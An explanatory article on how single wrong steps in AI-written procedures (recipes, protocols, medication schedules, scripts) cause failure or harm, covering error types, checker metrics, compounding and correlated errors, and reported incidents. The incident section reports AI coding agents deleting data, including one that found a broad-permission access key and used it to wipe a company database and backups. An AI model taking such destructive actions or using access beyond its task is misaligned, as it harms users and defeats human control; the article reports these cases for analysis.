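# Single wrong steps in AI-written procedures and how to check each step

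## What a step contains and how it can be wrong

A procedure is an ordered list of steps for reaching a stated goal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write procedures such as recipes, laboratory protocols, medication schedules and scripts that install software. One wrong step can spoil the result or injure the person who follows it, even if every other step is right. Here is a recipe for four hamburgers, like one a chatbot might write.

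1. Take 600 g of minced beef out of the refrigerator.
2. Divide it into four equal portions.
3. Shape each portion into a patty 2 cm thick.
4. Wash your hands with soap.
5. Heat a tablespoon of oil in a heavy frying pan.
6. Sprinkle a teaspoon of salt over the patties.
7. Fry the patties for four minutes on the first side.
8. Turn them and fry until a thermometer in the centre shows 54 °C.
9. Rest the patties on a clean plate for three minutes.
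10. Serve in split buns with lettuce and tomato.

Nine of the ten steps are fine, but step 8 gives the wrong temperature, 54 °C. That is a common target for a medium-rare steak, where the risk is small because the bacteria are on the outside of the cut and the pan kills them. Mincing spreads those bacteria throughout the meat. The United States Department of Agriculture's minimum for minced beef is 71 °C (160 °F), a tested safety threshold that food scientists call a critical limit. The hamburger will probably look right and taste good, but some people who eat it may fall ill.

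People often ask AI for procedures. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues that put how-to advice at about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice is now the most common use, at 28.1% of requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because practical advice covers much more than how-to questions and the newer figure counts requests rather than conversations. Some requests have high stakes. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found that, of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026, one in ten was mainly about health and medicine, more than for any other subject, though only some of those people will have wanted steps to follow.

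### The parts of a step

In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built to check biology protocols. They split each step into an action, the materials it works on, and its quantities or conditions, such as a temperature or a duration. They also track the state that earlier steps must produce before this one can work.

In step 8 of the recipe, the action is turning and frying, the material is the patties, and the condition is the temperature at the centre. Steps 5 and 7 supply the required state, a hot pan holding patties already brown on one side. Step 8 should produce a new state, meat that is safe to eat, and steps 9 and 10 rely on it.

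State is the hard part to check because it mostly isn't written in the step itself. A cook who knows about minced beef can see from step 8 alone that 54 °C is wrong, but has to read all the earlier steps to see that a step calls for an ingredient nobody has prepared yet.

If step 8 leaves the meat undercooked, steps 9 and 10, which depend on it, could also be counted as wrong. Shao and colleagues label the step that contains the violation and do not mark unchanged later steps as wrong because of it. This convention seems sensible, since a cook who corrects step 8 has nothing left to fix, and it is the one to assume wherever a count of wrong steps appears here.

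### Six kinds of error

Researchers do not agree on one list of errors. Shao and colleagues use four types, one for each part of the step. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that turns written protocols into work plans for laboratory staff and machines. It also uses four types, but divides errors differently: a replaced parameter or reagent, a deleted critical step, an inconsistency between two distant steps, and an instruction too vague to carry out. The six kinds below cover both lists.

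| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The operation does not suit the task | Code: a script deletes the old settings folder where it should copy it |
| Wrong material | The operation is right, the thing it works on is not | Medicine: rapid-acting insulin at bedtime in place of the long-acting kind |
| Wrong quantity or condition | A number, unit, temperature or time is off | Biology: incubation at 4 °C where the protocol needs 37 °C (Li and colleagues) |
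| Missing step | A later step needs something that no earlier step provides | Biology: washing labelled cells without first quenching, that is, stopping, the labelling reaction (Li and colleagues) |
| Wrong order | The steps are all there, in a sequence that does not work | Chemistry: water poured into concentrated sulfuric acid, which can boil and spatter, instead of acid poured slowly into water |
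| Missing detail | The step is too vague to carry out reliably | Food: glazed nuts for a slow cooker, with no cooking times and no word on when the lid comes off (Chang and colleagues) |

A wrong material can be very hard to see. One of Shao and colleagues' examples is a five-step computer procedure for cleaning up a draft genome, the rough sequence that software assembles from many overlapping fragments called reads. Step 2 should align the reads with the draft, but the altered version aligns the draft with itself. The action and tool are the same, but this comparison cannot show where the draft differs from the reads.

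A missing step leaves no bad sentence to find. Chang and colleagues asked models how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment under a procedure that gives the co-owners 30 days to buy it first. One model's answer had the seller notify the co-owners by letter, keep the postal receipt and then sign the transfer before a notary. Each step is reasonable, but the answer omits the 30-day wait. Only someone who knows about the wait or has a correct version of the procedure will notice. To count the error, the natural solution is to mark the step that comes too early, here the signing. Shao and colleagues do roughly this with their state errors, which cover both missing steps and steps in the wrong order, because either fault leaves a later step without what it needs.

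Inconsistencies between steps are even harder to assign to a single step. In Li and colleagues' illustration, a protocol prepares one number of samples and later uses reagents for a different number, though each step is sound on its own. The error is a wrong quantity in whichever step disagrees with the rest of the protocol, but a short protocol may not contain enough other steps to show which one that is.

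Many differences from a standard procedure are not errors. A cook can shape the patties before or after washing the lettuce. Chang and colleagues give the example of a terracotta pot meant as a gift, where a different message on the pot does not count against the model, and Shao and colleagues do not treat an omitted optional detail as a mistake. A checker that compares a procedure with a standard version and marks every difference will therefore mark many harmless ones.

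### Spoiled results and injured people

Chang and colleagues use the term *critical failure* for a fault serious enough to prevent a procedure from reaching its goal or to make the instructions unusable. Such a fault isn't necessarily harmful. A *harmful step* is one that can injure someone or destroy something, whether or not the procedure reaches its goal.

A wrong step can make a procedure fail, or it can cause harm even when the procedure achieves its goal. If a protocol gives the overnight incubation temperature for bacteria as 4 °C instead of 37 °C, the bacteria will barely grow and the experiment will fail, but the biologist loses only a day. If a schedule for an adult with a fever lists 2 g of paracetamol every four hours, the fever will probably come down, but the total is 12 g a day, which is three times the usual adult maximum and enough to damage the liver. Similarly, an install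 script can install the new program and erase the user's documents in the process.

The hamburger recipe is the same kind of case as the paracetamol. It achieves the goal of four juicy hamburgers, so a grader who asked only whether the steps achieve the goal could fairly pass it. If the goal were "four juicy hamburgers that are safe to eat", the same 54 °C would be a critical failure. The grade therefore depends on how the goal is worded, and few people who ask for a recipe say that the food should be safe, because they take it for granted.

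### Why a fluent text can hold a wrong number

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the continuations that its training has made likely. After "until a thermometer in the centre shows", a number has to come next. Both 54 and 71 fit the grammar, and 54 is a likely continuation because it appears in many steak recipes near the words "beef" and "thermometer". Nothing else in the recipe has to change to fit the 54, so smooth prose is poor evidence that a figure is right.

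The form of a recipe makes matters worse because it normally includes a specific temperature, and a model without a reliable value tends to supply one anyway. In principle, it could leave a blank or look the figure up, as a person who had forgotten it might. Training can reinforce the habit. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs independent tests of models, points out that grading that rewards right answers without penalising wrong ones gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question.

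Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. It tests the model on factual questions in six fields, including health, law and software engineering, and allows it to decline. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partly right or declined, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong.

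The rates differ widely between current models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. Newer models do not always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the previous version of the test had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, and it then rose again.

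Gemini 4 Argon answers 48% of the questions correctly and 4% of the remaining 52% wrongly, which is about 2 wrong answers in every 100 questions. Carbon gets 58% right and about 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which the company calculates as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together with the model's 50% guessing rate, that implies roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore gives more correct answers than either Gemini model, but also several times as many wrong ones.

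These results don't measure how often recipes contain wrong steps. The test consists of hard questions, and the safe temperature of a hamburger is easy to find. In a procedure, the model can also leave a figure out, which the test does not count as a wrong answer. The model did this with the glazed nuts, where its version had the cook stir "until the glaze thickens" and gave no times. A model trained to guess less might well write fewer wrong quantities but leave out more details, unless it also learns to tell the reader which value to look up.

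### How to score a checker

Most of the evidence on checking relies on three tools. A *reference procedure* is a version that somebody accepts as correct and compares other versions with. Acceptance does not prove that the procedure is correct, and Shao and colleagues state that they do not treat theirs as a guarantee that the experiment works. A *planted error* is a mistake that researchers deliberately put into a correct procedure, so that they know in advance which step a checker should find. A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's output.

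Suppose the hamburger recipe also told the cook, in step 9, to rest the patties on the plate that had held the raw meat. Steps 8 and 9 are now wrong, and the other eight steps are right. A checker that flags steps 3, 7 and 8 catches the error in step 8, misses the one in step 9, and raises false alarms on steps 3 and 7.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the wrong steps that the checker flags | 1 of 2, or 50% |
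| Precision | Share of the flagged steps that are in fact wrong | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| False alarm rate | Share of the correct steps that the checker flags | 2 of 8, or 25% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 40% |

The table omits plain accuracy, the share of all steps that the checker judges correctly, because a checker can score well on it without finding any errors. This checker judges seven of ten steps correctly, so its accuracy is 70%. A checker that never flagged anything would be useless but score 80%. The same problem occurs with real test sets. On Shao and colleagues' 11,701 protocol steps, answering "correct" every time would score 88.53%.

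Precision depends heavily on how rare the errors are. If 100 ten-step recipes have 20 wrong steps among their 1,000, a checker with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% finds 18 of the wrong steps but also flags 49 of the 980 correct ones. Even with this low false alarm rate, nearly three in four flags are mistaken, and a cook who looks up every flagged step checks 49 of them needlessly.

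F1 combines recall and precision into one number, which is useful for ranking checkers, but it gives a missed error and a false alarm the same weight. This is hard to defend for a procedure that can hurt someone. The cook can rule out a false alarm about step 3 in a minute with a ruler, but a missed error in step 8 may put a guest in hospital. All four measures also assume that the checker does *localisation*, which means identifying which step is wrong. A checker that reported only that the recipe contained an error would be right, but the cook would still have to find the 54.

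## The arithmetic of one wrong step

Suppose a model gets each step of a procedure wrong with probability *p*, and mistakes in different steps are independent. All *n* steps are then right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the procedure contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
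| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

If a model gets one step in a hundred wrong, nearly one in five of its 20-step procedures will contain a mistake. To have a 95% chance of getting all 20 steps right, it can get only about one step in 390 wrong.

It is easy to miss a dangerous step when looking only at an average score. A 20-step medication schedule with a single tenfold overdose has a step accuracy of 95%, which looks high. An average across many schedules also doesn't show how many contain errors. If 100 schedules of 20 steps have a step accuracy of 95%, they contain 100 wrong steps. The number of schedules without errors could be anywhere from 0, if each schedule has one wrong step, to 95, if five schedules have every step wrong. The formula gives about 36, assuming that errors are independent.

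That assumption is false, and so is the assumption that all steps matter equally.

### Error rates over long sequences

The best evidence on independence comes from long, repetitive tasks in which researchers know the right answer at every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

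All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. At a constant error rate of 1%, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the rate must have been higher than the first turn suggested. Sinha and colleagues found that it rose as the task went on.

The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Their explanation is that a language model continues the text it is given, so errors in that text make another error more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering did not, even when every earlier total was wrong.

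Such reasoning also made much longer runs possible. GPT-5, a 2025 model, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single answer and be right at least 80% of the time, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps, which would spoil only one 20-step procedure in 500. That figure doesn't carry over to recipes, because the researchers supplied every number the models needed, whereas a model writing a recipe has to supply the numbers itself and can get one wrong, such as by giving 54 °C for a hamburger.

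In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their version had 20 disks and took 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they called the model afresh with only the solution method, the previous move and the current position. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by *k* votes.

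If a single sample is wrong with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))ᵏ).

Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000 tries. Without voting, that means about 1,000 errors over the puzzle's million moves. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion, or a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle, and the system did finish without an error.

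Even here the errors were not fully independent. Some moves got two wrong votes in a row more often than chance would predict, mostly when Meyerson and colleagues counted long or malformed answers. One move took 18 votes to settle because several samples misread which disk was on top of a stack.

On a different puzzle, voting stopped working well as the puzzle grew. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With voting on every move, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the version with 11 pieces a side in 76% of runs, but the version with 12 in only 16%. The larger puzzle takes 168 moves instead of 143, so a constant error rate per move would have lowered success only to about 72%.

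On most moves o4-mini was almost never wrong, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and taking more votes on those moves did not help. Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the model work out eight moves at a time whenever its samples disagreed, so that a bad move might show up later as a contradiction. With this method, the model solved the 13-piece version in 76% of runs.

The simple formula can also underestimate how often a procedure succeeds. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a small open model compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 calls to simple tools, each depending on the last. At a 1% error rate per call, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. The model succeeded in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, or 62%. Another 71 runs, including some that the researchers aborted, produced none. The failures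 were again not random, and seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation.

No one can yet predict how a given model's error rate will change with length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, concludes that the necessary theory does not exist. The formula is best used as a rough guide to how quickly small error rates add up, not as a forecast for a particular protocol.

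### Why voting leaves shared mistakes in place

Voting corrects occasional slips, so if a model usually writes 71 °C for minced beef, that answer wins. But if 60% of its samples give the steak temperature, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. By the formula above, voting picks 71 °C only 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten.

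*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model of nine voters who usually err independently but sometimes share a failure that affects all of them at once. Suppose each voter is normally wrong 10% of the time, but on 2% of steps a common misconception raises this to 90%. A majority of the nine is then wrong on less than 0.1% of ordinary steps and nearly all steps with the misconception, or about 2.1% overall, compared with 11.6% for a single voter. Adding more voters cannot bring the error rate below 2%, which is enough to put an error in about a third of 20-step procedures.

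Asking different models helps somewhat. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how closely errors go together, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (they always coincide), and found 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On 30 hard competition math problems, a panel of four different models giving one answer each was 70% accurate, compared with 43% for 32 samples of a single model.

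Results on science questions were less encouraging. On a graduate-level test, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 3% of the questions. All four seldom agreed on this test, and when they did, they were wrong nearly a quarter of the time. In one of these shared errors, every model reported a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit.

Models share errors in other fields too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they share more of their errors.

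Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small, older models 64 times on each of 198 hard science questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. With Llama-3-8B, it lowered that chance on 65.7%. Chemistry was the worst subject for both models.

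Taking several votes from a checker has the same weakness. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models that check mathematical solutions step by step. On one measure, which used solutions the researchers had altered, majority voting cut the score of the open model GPT-OSS 20B from 76.3% to 32.0%. Voting helped a different model, but only after training had taught it a better way to check. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues that several model judges that miss the same errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. Five judges that all accept 54 °C may have learned it from the same steak recipes. A table of tested temperatures is a better check because any errors in it come from a different source.

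### Weighing steps by the harm they can do

The compounding formula counts a crooked patty and a dangerous temperature as one error each. To tell them apart, let *pᵢ* be the chance that step *i* is wrong and *sᵢ* the average harm if it is. Then

expected harm = *p₁s₁* + *p₂s₂* + … + *pₙsₙ*.

Unlike the compounding formula, this sum does not require errors to be independent, because averages add up even when the events are linked. It assumes that the harms also add up, so it needs an extra term for two faults that are dangerous only in combination, such as a double dose of one drug and a second drug that slows its removal from the body.

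Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models write the ten-step hamburger recipe, and that a wrong temperature counts as 1,000 points of harm and any other mistake as 1. The first model has a 2% chance of getting any given step wrong. The second has a 5% chance of getting the temperature wrong, but only a 0.5% chance of error on each of the other nine steps. A buyer who chose by average step accuracy would pick the second model, at 99.05% against 98%, even though its expected harm is about 50 points per recipe, against about 20 for the first.

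Severity also depends on whether anyone catches the mistake in time. *MASIF* (2026) classified intermediate errors made by teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks themselves. The agent that made the error corrected it soon afterwards in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. An agent can recover because it sees what happens after each step. A printed recipe cannot change, so the cook has to catch the error, and a cook may notice a burning pan but will not notice bacteria that survive cooking.

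If a checker flags a wrong step *i* with probability *rᵢ*, and someone then fixes the step, the expected harm from that step falls from *pᵢsᵢ* to *pᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)*sᵢ*. A checker that catches 90% of wrong steps can therefore still leave much of the harm in place if the 10% it misses are mostly doses and temperatures, where errors can be severe.

### How many flags are right

As errors become rarer, a smaller share of a checker's flags are right. Published rates show how large this effect can be. Shao and colleagues prompted GPT-6-luna, an OpenAI model, to judge the steps of biology protocols with planted errors. The model flagged 56.6% of the wrong steps and 8.4% of the correct ones.

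At those rates, GPT-6-luna would miss the error in a 20-step protocol with one wrong step 43% of the time. It would also raise false alarms on 8.4% of the 19 correct steps, or about 1.6 per protocol.

Most protocols may have nothing wrong with them, though. Suppose that one in ten contains a single wrong step, which is roughly what an error rate of 0.5% per step would produce. A laboratory that checks 1,000 protocols of 20 steps each would then have 100 wrong steps and 19,900 correct ones to judge. GPT-6-luna would flag 57 of the wrong steps and 1,666 of the correct ones, so only about 3% of its 1,723 flags would be right. BioPRM, the checker that Shao and colleagues trained for this task, has a recall of 70.3% and a false alarm rate of 1.6%. It would flag 70 wrong steps and about 320 correct ones, so about 18% of its flags would be right.

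| Share of 20-step protocols with one wrong step | GPT-6-luna: flags that are right | BioPRM: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 70% |
| One in two | 15% | 53% |
| One in ten | 3% | 18% |

On Shao and colleagues' test set, the shares were 41% and 85%. The shares in the table are lower because wrong steps are rarer there, not because either checker performs worse. About half the test protocols contained an error, and the protocols were short, so more than 11% of all steps were wrong, compared with only 0.5% in the one-in-ten case.

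A flag that is right 3% of the time can still be worth following up, because a flagged step is more than six times as likely to contain an error as a step picked at random. The laboratory has to look up about 30 flagged steps for each error it finds, which takes an hour at two minutes a step. That is a short time to spend on an error that could injure someone, but a long time if the error would only waste a cup of flour. With BioPRM, the laboratory would have to look up five or six flagged steps for each error.

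The absence of flags gives only limited reassurance. If the checker's mistakes on different steps are independent, GPT-6-luna flags at least one step in 83% of flawless 20-step protocols. When a protocol passes without a flag, the chance that it contains an error falls only from 10% to about 5%.

All these figures assume that the published rates carry over to real protocols, which nobody has shown. The test protocols had at most seven steps, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models check the work of AI agents, found that the models had particular trouble locating the first error in the longest runs. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. If a researcher changes 37 °C to 4 °C, the checker is not especially likely to make the same mistake. But if a model writes the wrong temperature by itself, a checker trained on much the same text may well accept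 it, and its recall on those errors could be far below 57%.

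## Reported cases of harm and near-harm

These six reported cases show what can happen when nobody catches a model's error in time. Most of the evidence comes from news stories and posts by the people affected, though one case has a medical report. Five of the six seem to have begun with an ordinary request.

| Case | Wrong step | Kind of error | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt substitute, 2025 | Sodium bromide in place of table salt | Wrong material or missing detail | Ordinary, exact wording unknown |
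| Supermarket meal planner, 2023 | Household cleaners in a drink | Wrong material | Chosen to provoke the tool |
| Christmas cake, 2025 | Three to four hours in the oven instead of one and a half | Wrong quantity or condition | Apparently an ordinary search |
| Lost folder, 2025 | Files moved into a folder that did not exist | Missing step | Ordinary |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A delete command during a routine task | Wrong action | Ordinary |
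| Website database, 2026 | Live database used as scratch space | Wrong material | Ordinary |

### The salt substitute

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily on psychiatric grounds.

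The man had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, is bad for health, and was surprised that the advice he found was only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. Bromide salts were once common in over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety, but too much of them causes bromism, a poisoning that can produce paranoia and hallucinations.

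His doctors suspected bromism before he told them about the experiment. His chloride reading was too high, and the usual test counts large amounts of bromide as chloride. A separate test put his bromide at 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range. He improved over three weeks in hospital and was still stable, without medication, two weeks after he left.

Eichenberger and colleagues could not establish what ChatGPT had told the man because they had no access to the conversation. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* describes another test, in which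 ChatGPT listed bromide only as a substitute for cleaning or disinfecting.

The error is therefore hard to classify. If ChatGPT recommended sodium bromide as a seasoning, it named the wrong material. If it said only that bromide can replace chloride, the statement was true of hot tubs but left out a crucial detail, and the man added the harmful step himself. Either way, a warning that bromide is not safe to eat might have stopped him.

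According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI responded that its terms rule out using ChatGPT to treat any health condition and that it has trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. But the man was changing his diet, not treating an illness, so he may not have thought the terms applied to him.

Newer chatbots seem to handle this question better. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* reports that Illingworth put it to four of them in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. Illingworth thought the answers were good but saw their omissions as the remaining problem.

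### The supermarket meal planner

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched an AI tool to help customers use up leftovers. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023) explains that the tool generated a recipe from at least three ingredients entered by the user. The political commentator Liam Hehir entered water and two household cleaners that give off a toxic gas when mixed, and the tool produced a recipe for an "aromatic water mix", the NZ Herald reported. Other customers also entered non-food items, and the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine* lists "poison bread sandwiches" among the results.

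Hehir was testing the tool, not making a drink, so this was a near-harm at most. Checking each step could not have fixed the recipe, because the instructions in such a recipe can be clear and in the right order, but no change to the method makes the ingredients safe. The tool should have produced no recipe. DishGen, another recipe generator, shows an error message when a user enters ingredients that could form a toxic combination, according to Engrav (2024), in *AI can generate recipes that can be deadly*.

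TechHQ's *AI recipe generator will leave you gassy* reported that PAK'nSAVE said it was disappointed that "a small minority" had used the tool inappropriately, and promised to keep adjusting its controls. The company also said its terms required users to be over 18, and added a notice telling them to use their own judgement before making any recipe. That advice is adequate for cleaning products, which most adults know not to drink, but much less useful for a hamburger recipe that gives a cooking temperature of 54 °C, because a cook who relies on the recipe for the safe temperature can't judge whether 54 °C is right.

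### Errors in search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In 2025 one gave a baking time of three to four hours at 160 °C for a six-inch version of a Christmas cake by the food blogger Eb Gargano, according to The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025). Gizmodo reported that Gargano's own page gives an hour and a half at the same temperature. The summary combined her work with other people's, and three to four hours would suit a larger fruit cake, so the figure may have come from another recipe.

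This is a critical failure, but it would probably ruin only one cake. The story came from Bloomberg, which interviewed 22 food writers. Google told Bloomberg that AI Overviews are a "helpful starting point to learn about a dish", as Tangermann reports in *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*. But a cook who only wants the baking time has little reason to read further.

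A better-known error from 2024, in which an AI Overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, had a different cause. In *AI Overviews*, Google traced errors of this kind to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums. The company said it builds the summaries to show only what top search results support, so mistakes usually come from misreading a question or a web page, not from invention. It then limited the use of satire and user-written posts. It also warned that many circulating screenshots were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy.

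A reader can catch the wrong time in the cake summary immediately by comparing it with Gargano's page. The pizza error needs a different check, because the forum post that the summary drew on did recommend glue.

In January 2026 *The Guardian* found an AI Overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said that patients should normally do the reverse, and that following the advice could make them more likely to die (Health Tech World, *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, 2026). Google disputed the investigation and said that many of its examples were "incomplete screenshots" (Search Engine Journal, *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*), but it still switched off AI Overviews for certain medical questions (Stuff, 2026). The journalists were looking for errors and asked experts to judge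 them, whereas a patient reading the same summary would probably not have known that anything was wrong.

### Commands that destroyed data

A coding agent usually runs each command as soon as it writes it, so a wrong step can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a cook can read a whole recipe before starting.

*Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, describes a case from July 2025. The product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, a coding assistant from Google, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The assistant correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the assistant carried on as if it had worked. When the destination folder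 does not exist, a move command can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name and replaced the one before it. Only one file survived, and attempts to undo the damage failed.

The plan was sensible on paper but lacked a check that the new folder existed, which makes this an error of state. Many people reading the plan would not have noticed that the check was missing.

The PocketOS case, in April 2026, involved a more obviously dangerous command. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent had a problem with its login credentials, searched local files, found an access key with broad permissions and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command deleted the main database and its backups in nine seconds, which led to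 a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and Railway's design. Early coverage described months of data as lost. Railway later said it had recovered the data and introduced a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The delay gives someone time to reverse a mistaken deletion, though an agent could still make one.

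The loss of a website's database is the clearest example of harm from a single wrong value. In July 2026, a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework some pages of a personal website and had connected the agent directly to the live database. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable database, which it empties before use. The agent gave it the live one, and the command emptied all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

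A developer skimming that command might well have approved it, because it is meant only to compare. As in the genome procedure that aligned a draft with itself, the right tool was given the wrong input. This time the agent caught the mistake, but only after the damage was done, when it stopped to check and reported that the database was gone and that it was responsible. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other copies, but had to rebuild the site. Antipov partly blames the set-up, which let the agent run destructive commands on live data without restricted permissions or human approval.

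In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* described a developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent had successfully completed most of its repair work before it rebuilt a test environment and treated links to the live files as ordinary folders. SC Media UK relied on TechRadar, which relied on a Reddit post that is no longer online, so both articles are based on one person's account.

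### What case reports can and cannot show

A good case report can prove that a path to harm exists. In the bromide case, a man followed an odd substitution for three months, and nobody stopped him until he reached a hospital. The case shows that people won't always check such a substitution, and that a seller or relative won't always step in.

Case reports cannot show how common such harm is, because that requires counts of both the harmful procedures and all the procedures people received. When PAK’nSAVE retired its meal planner in March 2025, it reported 144,000 visits and about 88,300 recipes. There is no matching count of unsafe recipes, and the well-known ones came from people who were trying to produce them. Google reported in 2024 that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview led to a violation of its content policies. Those policies cover potentially harmful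 or obscene material, so an instruction to bake a cake for four hours probably would not violate them.

The reported cases are also an unusual sample, because someone had to notice the error and trace it to an AI. That is easy when a database disappears. If the guests who ate the undercooked hamburgers fell ill two days later, they might blame another food, and few of them would check step 8. Wrong temperatures and times in food instructions are therefore probably more common than the published cases suggest. On the other hand, a link to AI makes an incident more newsworthy. Psychiatric Times (2025) remarked that AI "stole the stage" in coverage of the bromide case. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

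Most of the cases also don't show whether another source would have done better. The cake is an exception, since Gargano's own page had the right time. In the bromide case, Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned bromide as a substitute, but the man might never have asked one. He had found only advice about sodium in his earlier reading, which is weak evidence that he would not have come across bromide without ChatGPT. Other people have developed bromism from supplements, sedatives and too much of a common cough medicine, with no chatbot involved. Human-written recipes also contain unsafe steps. A fair comparison would put the same ordinary requests to a model and to the sources people would otherwise use, and have experts check both sets of answers without knowing where each came from.

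## Recipes and food safety plans checked against tested limits

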